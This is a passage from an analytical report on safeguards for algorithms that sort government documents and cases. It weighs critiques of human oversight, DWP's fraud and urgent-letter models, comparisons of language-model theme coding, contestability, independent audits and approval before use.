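Green has a more basic objection to safeguards of this kind. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, others require officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't provide the protection these rules are meant to ensure, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and pay more attention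 to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

On this view, human oversight can make matters worse by making a flawed tool look safe. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. After a facial recognition error led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition hadn't failed. Yet the department's leaders had chosen a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

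Green also describes how institutions use human oversight to defend a tool, promoting its accuracy but playing down its role when it is criticised. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. A benefits office can similarly argue both that its software finds urgent letters better than staff do and that staff will catch the software's mistakes.

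A Wisconsin court faced a similar difficulty when it allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score can't change any decision, there is no reason to use it.

#### How far the objection applies to sorting

The objection is strongest for documents below the cut-off, because nobody reviews them. It is weaker when the reviewer can check the tool's answer directly. A case manager can check whether a flagged message is urgent, but a judge can't check a prediction about what someone will do in two years. Staff in Allegheny also overrode many wrong scores, which Green mentions as an exception.

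The objection applies more strongly to some changes to the reviewer's task than to others. Green mainly objects to rules that require a person's involvement on the assumption that it will work. DWP's random cases, by contrast, produce evidence about the tool, and preliminary judgements produce evidence about the reviewer. But an office that collects this evidence and never acts on it would still fit his description of false comfort.

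#### Approval before use

Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the explanation and wait for public review and approval. It could not use a tool that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even if a person checked every result.

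Before using its urgent-message flag, DWP might have had to show that case managers still notice urgent messages that the software misses. That would address the risk that staff come to rely on the red marks. But approval takes time, and if the whitemail scanner does find suicidal claimants whose letters would otherwise wait, every month of review leaves some of them without that help. A limited trial with a comparison group could provide the evidence without withholding the tool from everybody.

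### Changes to the output

Many reviewers see the software's summary or list of themes before they see any documents, so another set of safeguards changes what the software shows them.

#### Several groupings side by side

Because language models disagree about themes, Najera and colleagues propose running several models, keeping their labels separate, and having people read the comments that the models label differently. This could spare people little reading, since at the level of disagreement in their test, someone would still have to read about 980 of the 1,260 comments.

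Running one model several times isn't a full substitute for running different models. When the researchers reworded the instructions, two lists from the same model shared 13% of their labels on average, while lists from different models shared only 3%. Part of this difference is wording, since "small business cost" and "burden on small shops" count as separate labels. Models can also all overlook the same point, and looking for disagreement between them would not reveal it.

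#### Rare themes and links to the original text

The Department for Transport's consultation tool already lists rare themes separately, although the lists can be long. An office could share such a list among people with different expertise, so that a lawyer checks it for legal defects and an engineer for technical ones.

Linking each theme to the responses behind it helps officials catch misleading labels. An official who clicks on "resistance to change" might find 200 people explaining why they can't use a phone app. Consult also records reasons for its choices, which a reviewer can compare with the response.

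But links can't reveal a point that has no theme. The software should also let officials start from the responses and see which sentences it has not assigned to any theme. In the bus pass example, this could show them the 30 sentences about the ministry's legal powers, even if the software had correctly assigned everything else those people wrote. Links and lists of unassigned sentences are easy to add, but they only help if officials open them, which an office could check by recording how often they do.

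### Challenge from the people affected

A person may notice mistakes in how a ranking treats her that reviewers and auditors might miss. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explores this possibility through parking enforcement in Amsterdam. Cars with cameras photograph number plates, and software checks whether each driver has paid. If a driver still hasn't paid after five minutes, an inspector looks through four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in any doubt.

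A driver who gets a fine knows that something has happened, can see the photographs on a website, and has six weeks to appeal. Another service will object on her behalf for free. An asylum applicant at position 4,000 in a queue may have no notice, no evidence, and no way to get someone to respond.

Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as systems that are "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their life, and that set up a procedure connecting the people affected with those in control. In one account they discuss, having a person in the loop isn't enough unless those affected can argue with that person.

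They also distinguish explanations, such as "Your letter ranked low because it contained none of our phrases", from justifications, such as "These phrases are a good test of urgency". A claimant who wrote "chucked out" needs to challenge the justification. An office that supplies only explanations can be fully open about a bad rule without having to defend it.

The evidence that contestability works is still limited. Alfrink and colleagues drew on an earlier, unvalidated framework of five system features and six development practices. They made a video of an imaginary contestable camera car and discussed it with 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. The interviews raised doubts about whether participants would represent the city. The interviews also suggested that cities need more capacity to run AI responsibly and should connect challenges to existing democratic procedures. Green's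 plan for public approval could run into the same problems.

#### Notice and a right to review

An office could tell people that software has ranked their letters and let them ask for a review. DWP states in its privacy policy that it may use AI on people's data to prevent fraud, but an applicant for an advance can't learn from that general statement whether a model referred her case. She can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model.

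In the example of the 10,000 letters, suppose the office writes to the 9,000 people below the cut-off. Half of the 40 with urgent problems ask for a review, and so do 5% of the others.

| | Letters to read | Urgent letters found | Letters read per urgent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that people request | 468 | 20 | 23 |
| Random sample of the same size | 468 | about 2 | 225 |

Even with many unnecessary requests, people's knowledge of their own situation makes the search about ten times more efficient. The reviews would take nearly half a day and wouldn't help the 20 people who didn't ask. Some of those people may be too ill to reply, or may have lost the home where the office sent the notice. Green similarly criticizes rights to human intervention because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them.

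Telling people immediately that a fraud tool has flagged them could warn those under investigation. The office could instead wait until it finishes the review, then tell the person that a model selected her case and how to dispute any record that contributed to the selection.

#### Independent audit

An audit can find patterns that nobody could see in a single case. DWP carries out its own for the model that scores benefit advances. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, the department compares groups by their

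relative likelihood = rate in one group / rate in the comparison group

DWP compares groups by the share of applications that the model marks as high-risk and the share of those referrals that staff then refuse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model refers 3% of applications from one age group and 2% from the comparison group, a relative likelihood of 1.5. If staff refuse 14% of the first group's referrals and 20% of the comparison group's, the relative likelihood of refusal is 0.7. Staff would then be checking the first group more often and finding less fraud per check. DWP treats a relative likelihood below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable.

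In its audit, DWP found that some age groups were more likely to be referred than people aged 35 to 44, although their referrals were less likely to be correct. It decided to retrain the model but kept using it in the meantime, and concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination or unfair treatment. The audit led to a change, but DWP decided how serious the problem was, even though it had the most to lose from a critical result.

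Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. It needs at least 70% of people to answer its optional equality questions, and too few of those with high-risk applications had done so. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes evidence from Amnesty International warning that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Even an auditor with full access to the code would lack the missing answers. An independent body could survey people after their cases close, though those who have just been suspected of fraud may not want to answer.

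An outside auditor can examine rules that the office won't publish. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, visited DWP and saw classified information about the advances model. It said it was satisfied that nationality isn't a risk factor, but couldn't publish the details. DWP's own assessment had found that the model referred people from outside the UK more often than UK nationals. Both findings can be true, because other details of a claim may be closely related to nationality.

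Confidential inspection is a reasonable answer to the evasion argument, but the public has to trust the auditor and can't check whether they asked the right questions. A stronger arrangement would let the auditor choose the cases, obtain the missing data, publish the error rates and require a response by a fixed date. That would cost more, and an auditor who depends on the office for access or funding might still hesitate to criticise it.

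### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Outsiders don't know that a tool exists or how it works | Good that it helps researchers; weak that it changes what offices do |
| Record on the file | Nobody can reconstruct why a document waited | Weak: plausible but largely untested |
| Random cases with hidden scores | Past findings confirm themselves, and reviewers anchor on scores | Moderate: DWP uses both to measure its model, but their effect on reviewers is unknown |
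| Reading before seeing the score | Reviewers anchor on the tool's answer | Moderate: some support from experiments, little from offices |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Reviewers agree because it is less work | Weak: indirect evidence from Allegheny County |
| Several groupings side by side | One model's themes set the agenda | Good that models differ; weak that showing the differences improves decisions |
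| Separate list of rare themes | Thresholds remove minority views | Moderate that it brings up more themes; unknown how many it misses |
| Links to the original text | Labels mislead, and summaries leave points out | Weak: cheap to provide, but only if officials use them |
| Notice and a right to review | People can't object to a ranking they don't know about | Weak: no direct test |
| Independent audit | The office overlooks or excuses uneven selection | Moderate: DWP's internal audit found a fault, but outside checks have been narrow |
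| Public approval before use | Human review makes a flawed tool look safe | Good that human review often fails; weak that public approval would work better |
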